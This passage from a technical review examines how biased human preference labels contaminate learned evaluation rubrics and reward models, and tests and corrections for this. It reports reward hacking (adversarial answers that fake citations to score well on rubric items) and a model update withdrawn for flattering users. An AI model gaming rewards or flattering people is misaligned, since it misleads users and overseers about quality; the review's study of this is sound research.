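Sodhi and colleagues also applied ARGO to a reward model trained on human comparisons of how web pages looked. The model compares pages with the same content but different designs. The resulting rubrics put the most weight on content quality, layout and typography, and less on usability and whether the page worked reliably. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken.

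This is a clear case of criterion deficiency. The raters judged appearance, as the task required, and their labels become deficient only when a developer uses them to measure the quality of the whole page. Sodhi and colleagues propose a separate reward for whether the page works, because reweighting comparisons of appearance cannot supply that information.

### Clarity and accuracy in Auto-Rubric

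*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that learns rubrics more directly from labels and needed only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model writes rubric items that explain why the preferred answer won. The method then combines the most varied items from all the pairs into a rubric with five broad dimensions.

The dimensions have no numerical weights, but Xie and colleagues removed each one in turn and measured how far the judge's accuracy fell. These are the results for the rubric learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels.

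| Dimension removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Clarity and structured presentation | 7.09 |
| Comprehensive and coherent coverage | 4.78 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency with context | 4.42 |
| Strict compliance with requirements | 3.72 |
| Fidelity to narrative and context | 3.68 |

These figures do not establish that the raters cared more about presentation than facts. A judge without an accuracy item may still notice errors and count them, in which case removing the item has little effect. The figures also depend on how much the dimensions overlap and how well the judge can score each one. Noisy accuracy scores can make accuracy look unimportant even when the labels reflect it perfectly, as in the earlier regression example.

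The clarity dimension also requires the judge to prefer concise wording and penalize filler and excessive formatting. Its large contribution is therefore poor evidence that the labels reward long or heavily formatted answers. It could equally mean that raters dislike answers that are hard to read.

### Weights in the DeepResearch generator

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) publish numerical weights in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They trained a language model to write a new rubric for every research question. Their data contained 5,651 questions, each with two long reports and at least three annotators' choices between them. During training, the model gained a point if its weighted rubric ranked the preferred report higher and lost a point if it did not. A second language model also rated the rubric's quality.

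On held-out questions, the best version agreed with the human choice 65.7% of the time, while a fixed general rubric agreed 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Two annotators agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs, so there was limited room for improvement.

In a sample rubric for a report on network failures, "clear structure" has a weight of 5 and technical errors have a weight of −2. The total score is the weighted sum divided by 29, which is what the positive and negative weights add up to. Going from the lowest to the highest score on structure therefore raises the total by 5/29, or 0.17. Going from no technical errors to the worst possible score lowers it by only 2/29, or 0.07, so a report full of false explanations could make up the loss with better headings.

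This imbalance probably came from the rubric writer's prompt rather than from the annotators. The prompt limits penalties to −1 or −2 but allows positive weights of up to 5. The writer must also include clear sections as a key item, worth 5 points, whenever a report needs a clear structure. Training could change which items the writer chose and how it weighted them within these limits, but the instructions ruled out a heavy penalty for errors from the start.

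The labels could not easily have corrected this, because Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the annotators saw them and kept only the two best reports for each question. The remaining comparisons are more informative about subtle differences, but they contain few obvious errors from which to learn how much accuracy matters. The annotators rated alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence. Accuracy was not a separate dimension, although the guidelines counted verifiable evidence towards usefulness.

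The unusually careful guidelines warned annotators not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations, required them to read both reports in full, and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. These precautions should produce better labels than quick votes do, but Lv and colleagues don't report testing whether they worked, for example by checking how often the longer report won when the content was equally good.

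The fitted weights in SurveyLens reflect a language model's preferences, so they cannot settle what human raters reward.

Xie and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and Sodhi and colleagues all report how well their rubrics agree with preferences, but none reports comparing the learned items or weights with a measure of quality independent of those preferences. Their rubrics can suggest what forms contamination might take, but the size of any contamination in them has not been measured.

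### Items that have to agree with the labels

One step in Auto-Rubric could turn a biased label into a rubric item that looks legitimate. A language model explains why the labelled winner was better, and a judge uses the explanation to compare the two answers. If the judge picks the other answer, the language model must revise its explanation, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, the judge picked the labelled winner in 86.1% of pairs with the first explanation and 95.8% after revision.

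In about one pair in ten, the language model's first explanation did not fit the label, and a later one did. Some of the first explanations were probably careless. But if a rater had picked the worse answer because it looked neater, the procedure would keep prompting the model until it produced a reason that fitted that choice. The result might be an item about "clarity", with nothing to show that it began as a rationalization. The later step that combines items favours variety, so it does not penalize unusual ones.

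In PReMISE, Roy and colleagues use preference labels to select rubric items. Before this selection, candidate items can reward opposite behaviors. Their rubric for HH-RLHF includes one item that rewards accepting the user's premise without challenge and another that rewards correcting misconceptions in the first sentence. The rubric for a set of expert votes from Chatbot Arena rewards section headers and comparison tables, while the one for HelpSteer3 penalizes bullet points that nobody requested.

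A reader might keep both items about false premises, for different situations, but the selection step only counts how often each agrees with the raters. If raters like having their premises accepted, this step is more likely to reject the item about misconceptions, even if nobody decided that flattery matters more than truth.

Across three judges and two prompt formats, the step raised agreement with the labels by about 10.6 points on UltraFeedback, but by only 1 to 2 points on each of the other three datasets. Xie and colleagues note that UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, so most of the average improvement came from matching a language model's preferences rather than people's.

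The judge's results without a rubric help explain the large gain. With the simpler prompt, one judge agreed with 82.0% of the UltraFeedback labels when it had no rubric. Agreement fell to 73.4% with the unselected rubric and rose to 82.7% after selection, so some of the original items must have led the judge away from the labels. The original rubric included items for simple structure, for leaving out irrelevant content and for admitting uncertainty within the first two sentences. Dropping the harmful items raises agreement whether or not they were sound. It was right if they were badly written, but if they were sound checks that GPT-4 had failed to reward, it removed corrections an owner might want a rubric to make.

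### Good predictions and easy exploits

Roy and colleagues also tested whether answers could score well on an item without having the quality it was meant to reward. For each item, one language model wrote 500 attacks, which were answers designed to do this. If an item required evidence, an attack might imitate citations without really supporting its claims. An attack succeeded if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and another model identified it as an exploit.

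They ran this and other tests on rubrics from six published methods: PReMISE, Auto-Rubric, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and AgentEval. AgentEval writes its items from a description of the task, and the others learn theirs from preferences. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The first results column is for judges that read the rubric and then choose an answer, and the second is for logistic weights fitted to the item scores.

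| Source of the rubric | Agreement, judge reads rubric | Agreement, fitted weights | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 67.5% | 61.4% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 65.7% | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, before selection | 65.0% | 66.5% | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 69.5% | 43.9% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 68.6% | 68.5% | 43.2% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 63.7% | 29.7% |

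AutoRule and AgentEval predict preferences equally well when a judge reads them, but attacks succeed half the time on AutoRule and only a third of the time on AgentEval. Agreement alone would give no reason to choose AgentEval, the safer of the two. None of the six sources led on every measure in the full audit, which also covered item design and score consistency.

There are reasons to doubt Auto-Rubric's apparent lead in both agreement and resistance to attack. Its agreement is among the lowest once Roy and colleagues fit weights to its item scores. Its items are also extremely narrow in this test. One checks the conversion of pounds to ounces, and on UltraFeedback the average item applied to only 3% of questions. Roy and colleagues point out that an attacker has little to exploit in an item that rarely applies. Resistance gained this way is of little use in a rubric meant to cover many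 tasks.

The selection step made attacks less successful on the three datasets other than UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, where it improved agreement most, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 39.4% to 42.4%. This shows that agreement can improve while resistance to attacks declines, but a small rise on one dataset does not establish that better agreement causes weaker items.

The attack rates are rough estimates. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, including 22 that the model had labelled as exploits, and agreed with the model on 16 of those 22. A successful attack also reveals a weakness in the rubric item or the judge, and that weakness may have nothing to do with biased labels. A third of the attacks on AgentEval's items worked, even though those items did not come from preference labels.

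Without a rubric, the judges averaged 68.7% agreement with the preference labels in the five of six settings where they gave usable results, about as high as with any of the rubrics. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the judge itself, and a rubric can predict preferences well while contributing very little. This is less of a problem with fitted weights, because the total then depends only on the item scores.

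### When the rubric becomes the reward

Errors in a rubric matter more once a model trains on it. In the earlier worked example, biased labels produced weights of 0.30 for accuracy and 0.55 for thoroughness, while the owner wanted 0.70 and 0.30. Suppose a change makes the model's answers one unit more thorough but one unit less accurate. The rubric total rises by 0.25, so training reinforces the change, even though quality falls by 0.40 under the owner's weights.

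Evidence from training is limited and partly reassuring. Xie and colleagues trained a small language model on the choices a judge made between answers using their HelpSteer3 rubric. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model won 54.2% of comparisons, or 57.0% after an adjustment for style. The same adjustment lowered the win rate of a version trained on a Skywork reward model's choices from 55.1% to 50.3%. On a second benchmark, adjusting for length lowered the rubric-trained model's win rate by 0.6 points and the Skywork version's by 3.3.

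This is good evidence that a rubric learned from human preferences need not teach a model to win through length and formatting. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the rubric's items on clarity and conciseness. They took the results for the Skywork version from another paper, so differences in the training set-up may explain part of the contrast. The adjustments also cannot show whether the model became more confident when wrong or made errors that the judge missed.

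Lv and colleagues used their rubric generator to train systems that search the web and write reports. With the stronger system and the more elaborate of two workflows, the overall score on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3. Training the same system on rubrics written by GPT-5 gave only 43.4, so learning from human preferences helped on this benchmark. But an LLM judge assigns the benchmark's four scores, which cover comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. A system could achieve the same gain by writing fuller and more readable reports with just as many false claims.

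A well-known case that involved no rubric shows how rewarding user approval can damage a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had liked the new model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

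Sodhi and colleagues see a similar risk in the rubric from ordinary users, which rewards affirming the user's view and accepting their premise. They did not train a model on either of their rubrics, so they have not shown that training on this one would produce the same flattery. A developer could at least read those criteria before training, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user liked a response.

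## Why agreement with held-out labels does not reveal contamination, and which tests do

Developers usually validate a fitted rubric by measuring its agreement with held-out labels. Liang and colleagues, for example, take their 89% agreement as evidence that task-specific weights bring rubric scores closer to human judgments of quality. This test helps detect overfitting, since weights that had picked up chance patterns in the training pairs would do worse on new ones, but it doesn't detect contamination. The held-out labels come from the same raters, so if they favour long answers in the pairs used for fitting, they favour them in the held-out pairs too. Liang and colleagues' test on unseen tasks has the same limit, because people chose between those answers in the same way.

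### Agreement and quality in the worked example

Take the version of the worked example in which raters like length and notice only half of each difference in accuracy. The fit gave accuracy a weight of 0.30 and thoroughness 0.55, while the owner wanted 0.70 and 0.30. Assume that the differences between answers are normally distributed and that raters make no random errors. How often two scores favour the same answer then depends only on the correlation r between them:

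agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Uncorrelated scores agree on half of the pairs, and perfectly correlated ones on all of them.

The fitted total, 0.30x₁ + 0.55x₂, has a variance of 0.4585 when the two items correlate 0.2. The raters' preference, 0.35x₁ + 0.30x₂ + 0.40z, has a variance of 0.5585. Their covariance is also 0.4585, because the regression residual is uncorrelated with the fitted total. Their correlation, r, is therefore 0.4585 / √(0.4585 × 0.5585), or 0.91, and the rubric agrees with the labels on 86% of pairs. The same steps give the other figures.

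| Weights (accuracy, thoroughness) | Correlation with labels | Agreement with labels | Correlation with true quality | Agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted (0.30, 0.55) | 0.91 | 86% | 0.85 | 82% |
| Equal (0.50, 0.50) | 0.88 | 84% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Owner's (0.70, 0.30) | 0.77 | 78% | 1.00 | 100% |

Ranking the three rubrics by agreement with the labels reverses their order by quality. A developer who replaced equal weights with fitted ones would report a two-point gain in agreement, but quality would fall by more than seven points. The owner's own weights would appear to be the worst of the three.

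Fitting to contaminated labels can still help. If the raters liked length just as much but noticed every difference in accuracy, the fitted weights would be 0.65 and 0.55. Scores using these weights would agree with true quality on 92% of pairs, more than scores using equal weights. But held-out agreement would be only 0.2 points higher than with equal weights, a smaller gain than the worse rubric achieves.

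*What Does the Model See?* (2026) gives some empirical support for this gap between agreement and weights. It compared 18 automated ways of labelling news videos, using the labels to predict viewer engagement. Methods that agreed better with human coders did not reliably give more accurate regression coefficients, and the median correlation between agreement and coefficient error was −0.14. Among three ways of showing a video to a model, the one with the highest agreement also had the smallest coefficient error in 17 of 42 cases, compared with 14 expected by chance. The labelling errors in this study are in the predictors rather than the criterion, so it supports the general point about agreement more than the specific one about contaminated preferences.

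### Reliable raters with a shared bias

Averaging several raters, the usual way to make doubtful labels more reliable, does not change the ratio of the fitted weights in the example, given enough pairs. This holds for any number of raters if each adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the preference they all share.

| Source of each label | Reliability | Agreement of fitted rubric with labels | Agreement of fitted rubric with true quality |
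|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.36 | 68% | 82% |
| Average of five raters | 0.74 | 78% | 82% |
| Average of very many raters | 1.00 | 86% | 82% |

Reliability here is the correlation between two sets of labels collected in the same way. Reliability and held-out agreement both rise with every added rater, even though the rubric does not improve. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, notes that averaging works only if errors are symmetric around zero and there are many raters. Averaging therefore does not remove a preference for length that all raters share, because that error is not centred on zero.

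Keeping only unanimous pairs, as Liang and colleagues did, removes pairs on which raters have weak preferences. These probably include many in which one answer is more accurate and the other is longer, since raters have a reason to choose either. The filter may therefore remove some of the best evidence that accuracy and length conflict. Replacing raw labels with a reward model's choices, as in ARGO, pools many raters' choices over similar answers. Individual raters' mistakes tend to cancel out, but the model can most easily learn a preference that runs through all the data.

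In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where people compared placements of advertising in chatbot answers, random halves of the data gave almost the same preferences, with a reliability of up to 0.975. The paper rightly concludes only that the preferences are reproducible, since two halves of the same pool would reproduce a shared bias equally well. Such a bias could also be temporary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction during a labelling job.

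*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration, using two panels that rated the same summaries. Both panels were reliable, at 0.79 for the average of three raters and 0.83 for the average of five. Yet one LLM judge looked strongly validated against one panel and was uncorrelated with the other. Both panels would have passed the usual correction for rater noise. The study covers one dataset, could not identify why the panels differed, and does not establish that either was right. It does suggest a warning sign that is easy to check. If almost none of the variation in a panel's ratings lies between the systems that someone wants to rank, the panel cannot validate that ranking, however reliable it is, although a panel that passes this check may still be wrong.

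Agreement between raters is also a poor upper bound on how well a rubric can match their labels. Lv and colleagues treat their annotators' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and conclude that most of their rubric generator's remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But random errors by either rater lower their agreement with each other, whereas a model of their shared preference adds no random errors of its own. In the example above, two raters would agree on 62% of pairs, and a perfect model of what they share would agree with either of them on 70%. Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), in *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, report that a fine-tuned model exceeded the average agreement between human coders on many features of video advertisements.

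Reliability still matters because random error makes every other check less sensitive, including the tests below. Hardy's *All that Glitters* analysed expert ratings of classroom teaching and found that when labels are poor, standard metrics can hide the quality of both the labels and the models.

### Scoring counterfactual pairs

The cheapest test needs no new preference labels. The developer uses the fitted rubric to score both answers in a counterfactual pair, such as a padded and an unpadded version of the same answer. The totals should be equal. If the rubric has an item for length, or the judge gives padded answers more credit for accuracy, the padded version will score higher. With the length-biased judge described earlier, the gap would be 0.36 per unit of length.

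*AD4EDU* (2026) applied a similar test to a rubric for audio descriptions of university lectures, which serve blind and low-vision learners. Each of its 250 controlled pairs matched a compliant description with one that had a known defect. The rubric detected the defect in over 85% of pairs in five categories, but in only 62.1% for redundancy, so a developer who used it as a reward would have a specific reason to worry about repetition. Accuracy also depended on how ties were counted. The rubric scored the two descriptions differently in 72% of pairs and was right on 88.3% of those. When the remaining ties were broken at random, its accuracy on all pairs was 77.6%.

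The test assumes that the edit changed nothing else. It also has a serious flaw, because the contaminated rubric in the agreement table would pass it. If the judge scores correctly, padding changes neither accuracy nor thoroughness, so both versions get the same total. The undeserved weight on thoroughness matters only when one response is more thorough and the other is better on another criterion.

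The pairs can expose it only if they set two wanted qualities against each other, like answers A and B in the earlier example, where the owner preferred one answer and the fitted weights scored the other higher. A developer can build such pairs by correcting an error in one version and adding useful detail to the other. Somebody then needs a target quality to decide which version should win.

### Refitting on other labels

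Another test is to fit the same items to a better criterion and compare the weights. If experts judged the example pairs as the owner would, accuracy would get 2.3 times as much weight as thoroughness, rather than about half as much, as it does under the original labels.

This can take few labels. Suppose experts rate how much better one answer is than the other, with a random error of one standard deviation. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the thoroughness weight would run from about 0.10 to 0.50, which excludes the fitted 0.55. A real comparison would need more pairs, because simple choices contain less information than ratings and a rubric with 15 items has many more weights to estimate.

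In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) reanalysed 1,412 online complaints in China to see whether accusing local officials of wrongdoing affected whether a complaint was reported to higher authorities. With expert labels for every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04. Three language models had similarly high scores for agreement with the experts, but their labels gave coefficients ranging from −1.87 to −0.39. An estimate that combined model labels with 500 randomly chosen expert labels was −1.28, with a confidence interval that included −1.04.

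The pairs shown to experts need to be chosen at random. If experts see only the pairs on which ordinary raters disagreed, the rubric items may correlate differently with length in that sample, and the weights could differ even if both groups had the same tastes. The test also misses any fault the experts share with the original raters, which is a real risk if the experts work fast and rely on headings.

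Verified outcomes do not depend on readers' tastes. A developer can check whether a program passes its tests, or whether a customer had to write again. If accuracy predicts these outcomes much better than it predicts the preference labels, the labels are probably deficient. But most outcomes cover only one part of the target. Weights fitted to whether code runs would not help determine how readable the code should be.

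Comparing groups of ordinary raters is easier than finding experts. Both groups must label the same pairs, which the ordinary users and policy experts in ARGO did not do, and the item scores must be the same for both. Suppose a second group is indifferent to length but misses errors just as often as the first. Its fitted weights would be 0.35 for accuracy and 0.30 for thoroughness, compared with 0.30 and 0.55 for the first group. The comparison would show that the groups disagree about thoroughness, but not which group is right. It would not show that both neglect accuracy, because their accuracy weights nearly match, and a developer might even take the match as confirmation that those weights are correct.

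Testing on a new rater is weaker still. *AD4EDU* fitted a logistic preference model to three raters and tested it on a fourth. This is a good check that the model did not just learn the three raters' quirks, but it cannot detect a preference that the fourth rater shares with them.

### Length at equal quality

A developer with an independent measure of quality can test whether longer answers score higher on the rubric than shorter ones of equal quality. Psychologists would treat the result as evidence about discriminant validity, which *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) describes as whether an evaluation can differentiate between constructs that should be distinct.

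The test is a regression of the rubric total on both quality and length. In the worked example, with the weights rescaled to sum to one, an extra unit of length adds 0.25 points under the fitted weights, 0.14 under equal weights and none under the owner's weights. The regression therefore detects the excess weight on thoroughness that padded pairs miss. A positive result does not prove that the labels are contaminated, because equal weights also produce one. They are set without the labels but still give thoroughness more weight than the owner wants.

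The result depends heavily on how accurately quality is measured. If half the variance in the quality measure is random error, even the owner's perfect rubric appears to reward length, by 0.09 points per unit, because longer answers in these data are somewhat better and a noisy measure doesn't account for all of that difference.

Using the raters' preferences as the measure of quality is worse. The fitted rubric would then appear to penalize length by 0.43 points per unit, because it rewards length less than the raters do. A developer might respond by adding a bonus for long answers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) relates the gaps between LLM judges and people to features of the answers, with a hidden human preference score as the standard. That standard is sensible if human preference is the target, but otherwise a judge that correctly ignores padding can look biased against long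 answers.

### A second rater as an instrument

A second, independent accuracy score can help show whether a low weight on accuracy comes from raters who overlook errors or, as in the earlier example of a noisy judge, from poor accuracy scores. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a later version of the paper by Overgoor and colleagues, proposes this for research on television advertising, where two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. The second rater's score acts as an instrument, a variable that helps isolate the part of the first score that is not measurement error.

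Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, write out the basic ratio in a study of how exposed different occupations are to AI. Let M₁ and M₂ be two scores for accuracy and y the strength of the raters' preference. Then

weight = Cov(y, M₂) / Cov(M₁, M₂)

Consider first a rubric with accuracy as its only item. Suppose that the preferences reflect the target quality perfectly, and that each score is real accuracy plus random error of equal variance.

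1. The covariance between the preference and either score is 0.76.
2. Ordinary regression divides this by the variance of the score, which is 2 because it includes the error. The result is 0.38, half of what perfect scores would give.
3. The covariance between the two scores is 1, because they share real accuracy but not their errors.
4. Dividing 0.76 by 1 gives 0.76, the correct slope.

With two items, the same idea requires solving two equations together. For the contaminated labels in the agreement table and an equally noisy judge, ordinary regression gives real accuracy a weight of 0.15 and thoroughness 0.58. Using the instrument changes these to 0.30 and 0.55. Noise in the judge's scores therefore explains part of the low accuracy weight, and better scoring would double that weight. But the weights are still far from the owner's 0.70 and 0.30, because the instrument recovers what the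 raters reward, including their faults.

A second set of preference labels cannot serve as a useful instrument here. Random error in the preferences does not bias the weights, so the instrument has no such bias to remove, and it cannot remove a bias that both sets share.

The method assumes that the two scorers' errors are unrelated, and that the second score is related to the preference only through real accuracy. Both assumptions fail if long answers look more accurate to everyone. Suppose both scorers add half a unit to the accuracy score for each unit of length. With accuracy as the only item, the estimated slope for the contaminated labels would be 0.56 instead of the correct 0.41, so the raters would seem to care more about facts than they do. Ogut and Yin point out that a distortion common to every measurement cannot be distinguished from a different definition of what is being measured,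 which in this case would be accuracy plus some length.

Egami and Shin suggest ways to make errors less alike, such as using language models from different families and human annotators who cannot see the other labels. Even human scores may depend on a language model. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used one for their tasks. With four or more yes-or-no scorers, a statistical test can compare the observed combinations of verdicts with those that independent errors would produce, though passing the test does not prove independence. Three scorers are too few because the model then has as many unknowns as the data have free frequencies.

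The instrument is also least precise when two people barely agree about accuracy, because Cov(M₁, M₂) is then close to zero and a small change in it changes the estimate a lot. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* likewise notes that low human reliability both creates the problem and makes it difficult to correct.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

Most of these tests assume that one answer in each pair is better, but sometimes both are acceptable or people reasonably disagree. An alternative is to drop human labels and check whether a judge contradicts itself. Feng and colleagues tested whether judges kept the same preference when the two answers swapped places, and whether their choices among six answers formed a consistent ranking. Across thirteen models, this consistency correlated about 0.8 with accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer was designed to look appealing, so it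 is a useful check on judges that compare answers directly. But a fitted rubric passes almost automatically, because adding up fixed scores for each answer always produces a consistent ranking, even if every point comes from length.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, let human raters mark every option they consider reasonable (a "response set") instead of making them select only one, as is usual (a "forced choice"). Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, validation with forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

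The same change could reveal a nuisance feature that works as a tie-breaker. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one. Forty find only the short one acceptable, ten find only the long one acceptable, and fifty would accept either. If four-fifths of those fifty pick the long answer when they have to choose, the vote is 50 to 50, and a rubric fitted to the forced choices would score the two answers equally. The response sets would show that 90 people accept the short answer and only 60 accept the long one.

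A developer can infer response sets from forced choices only by knowing how raters choose when they would accept either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, assumes that all raters do this the same way, which is doubtful if some favour long answers much more than others do. Collecting response sets directly avoids the assumption, but it does not help when raters miss an error, because someone who believes an invented refund rule will sincerely mark an answer containing it as acceptable.

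## Ways to correct the weights

Developers can correct contaminated weights by changing the fit, the finished scores, the training data or the labels. We can compare these remedies on the worked example because we know the true quality of its answers. Its raters like length and notice only half of each difference in accuracy. The fit gives accuracy a weight of 0.30 and thoroughness 0.55, while the owner wants 0.70 and 0.30. The fitted rubric agrees with true quality on 82% of pairs.

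### Fit the nuisance feature, then drop it

Length biases the weights because the fit can only account for the raters' preference for longer answers through the rubric items. To correct this, the developer can add length to the fit as an extra variable, estimate all the weights together, and score answers with the item weights alone. In the example, the fitted weights are 0.35 for accuracy, 0.30 for thoroughness and 0.40 for length. Scores that leave out the length term agree with true quality on 92% of pairs. Their agreement with held-out labels falls from 86% to 83%, so a developer who relied on that figure would reject the correction.

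This removes the contamination but not the deficiency. The raters still miss half of each difference in accuracy, so accuracy has 54% of the weight instead of 70%. Answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B, and B is 1.4 units more thorough. A still loses, but by 0.07 instead of 0.47.

Two public evaluations made the method well known in 2024. One was Chatbot Arena, which calls it style control and ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit that has one strength per model instead of one weight per item. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes adding to this fit the differences between two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The difference in length is divided by the answers' combined length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and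 40. Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The other evaluation was AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the request and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero then gave an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Before this adjustment, one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking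 of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The narrower range is better evidence than the higher correlation with Arena. The correlation shows that the adjusted judge agrees more closely with Arena's voters, but those voters also favor longer responses. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the voters may focus on surface features.

Arena still uses style control and has extended it. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added controls for the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the answer. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for votes cast in the middle of a conversation, one for a preference for the answer on the left and one for an advantage held by models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier replies (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). However, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary fit by default in August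 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In rubrics too, a length correction estimated on one task may not suit another.

### When dropping the length term does harm

Dropping the length term does harm if length is a proxy for something the owner wants. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and better.

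Suppose raters have no preference for length and reward exactly the target quality, but the rubric has no item for thoroughness. Length then gets a weight of 0.18 because longer answers tend to be more thorough. Deleting the length term lowers agreement with true quality from 91% to 88%, because no other term directly credits thoroughness.

A thoroughness item that the judge scores badly causes a milder version of the problem. If half of the variance in its scores is noise, the item gets a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.21 if length were left out of the fit, and length gets 0.11. In both versions of the problem, the developer sees a positive weight on length and can't tell from it whether raters like long answers or complete ones.

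The method also doesn't remove a length bias in the item scores. Take the judge that adds half a unit to an answer's accuracy score for every unit of length, and raters who notice every error but also prefer longer answers. The inflated accuracy scores already account for most of this preference, so the length term gets a weight of only 0.05. Dropping it changes almost nothing, and an answer one unit longer still scores 0.35 higher. A developer might conclude from the small weight that raters don't care about length.

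Adding a correlated variable also makes the other weights less certain. With 100 pairs and the same random error as before, the 95% confidence interval for the thoroughness weight would run from about 0.05 to 0.55.

Dubois and colleagues also guard against deliberate abuse. A developer could cut short a model's answers to the requests it handles badly. The fit would then attribute the model's losses to length, and the adjustment would cancel them. They prevent this with a weak penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model first. The same problem can arise in a rubric without any abuse. If a model gives short answers whenever it doesn't know something, the length term can absorb part of the penalty for not knowing.

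### Adjust the finished scores

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and correct the total score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models, without new labels, by estimating the average reward at each length and subtracting it. Suppose answers of about 300 words have an average reward of 2.0 and answers of about 100 words average 1.2. When the method compares a 300-word answer with a 100-word one, it subtracts 0.8 from the longer answer's lead. The best version takes the averages from a smooth curve fitted to nearby lengths.

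Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a known better and worse answer. Across 33 reward models, accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, with individual changes from about −1 to +9. Subtracting the same fixed amount per character for every model gave a gain of 2.18 points.

They also trained two small language models with adjusted rewards from two reward models. In one combination of language model and reward model, adjusting the rewards cut the average answer length from 2,404 characters to 1,867. Average performance on eight standard benchmarks fell from 62.7 before training to 60.5 with the original rewards, but only to 61.9 with the adjusted ones. The adjusted rewards also did better on these benchmarks in the other three combinations. These benchmark results are more convincing than the gains Huang and colleagues report on length-controlled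 AlpacaEval, which also adjusts for length.

The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length, but in the worked example it does, because thorough answers are longer. The adjustment subtracts 0.33 for each unit of length, which makes the total uncorrelated with length but leaves agreement with true quality at 82%. The rubric still gives thoroughness too much weight, and it now also penalizes longer answers even when they are no worse. If the owner started with perfect weights, the same adjustment would lower agreement with true quality from 100% to 93%.

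Huang and colleagues offer a constant that reduces the correction when the assumption fails. In the example, subtracting half as much raises agreement with true quality to 84%. But choosing the right constant requires a measure of quality that is independent of the labels, and a developer with such a measure could use it to set the weights directly.

The adjustment works better when the bias is in the item scores. With the length-biased judge from above and the length term dropped from the fit, the total agrees with true quality on 88% of pairs. Subtracting the average score at each length raises this to 93%. The two methods correct different faults, so a developer who uses only one should first find out whether the raters or the judge reward length.

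### Calibrate the judge to people

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) corrects judges that compare answers directly. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people prefer the first answer in about 70% of the pairs where the judge gives it a 70% chance. A judge can be calibrated overall but not on pairs where the first answer is much longer. Multicalibration requires calibration within many such groups at once.

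CallM needs a set of answer pairs with human labels. For each pair, it takes the judge's probability and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ in meaning. It then searches for groups of pairs where the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, and corrects those probabilities. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, though naming them helps.

Across five datasets, the error linked to length fell by a median of about 60%, and accuracy in predicting people's choices rose by about 4.6 points on average. On the dataset with the most labels, the remaining length error was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next-best method. Naming the length groups explicitly in CallM reduced the length error by about another third on average.

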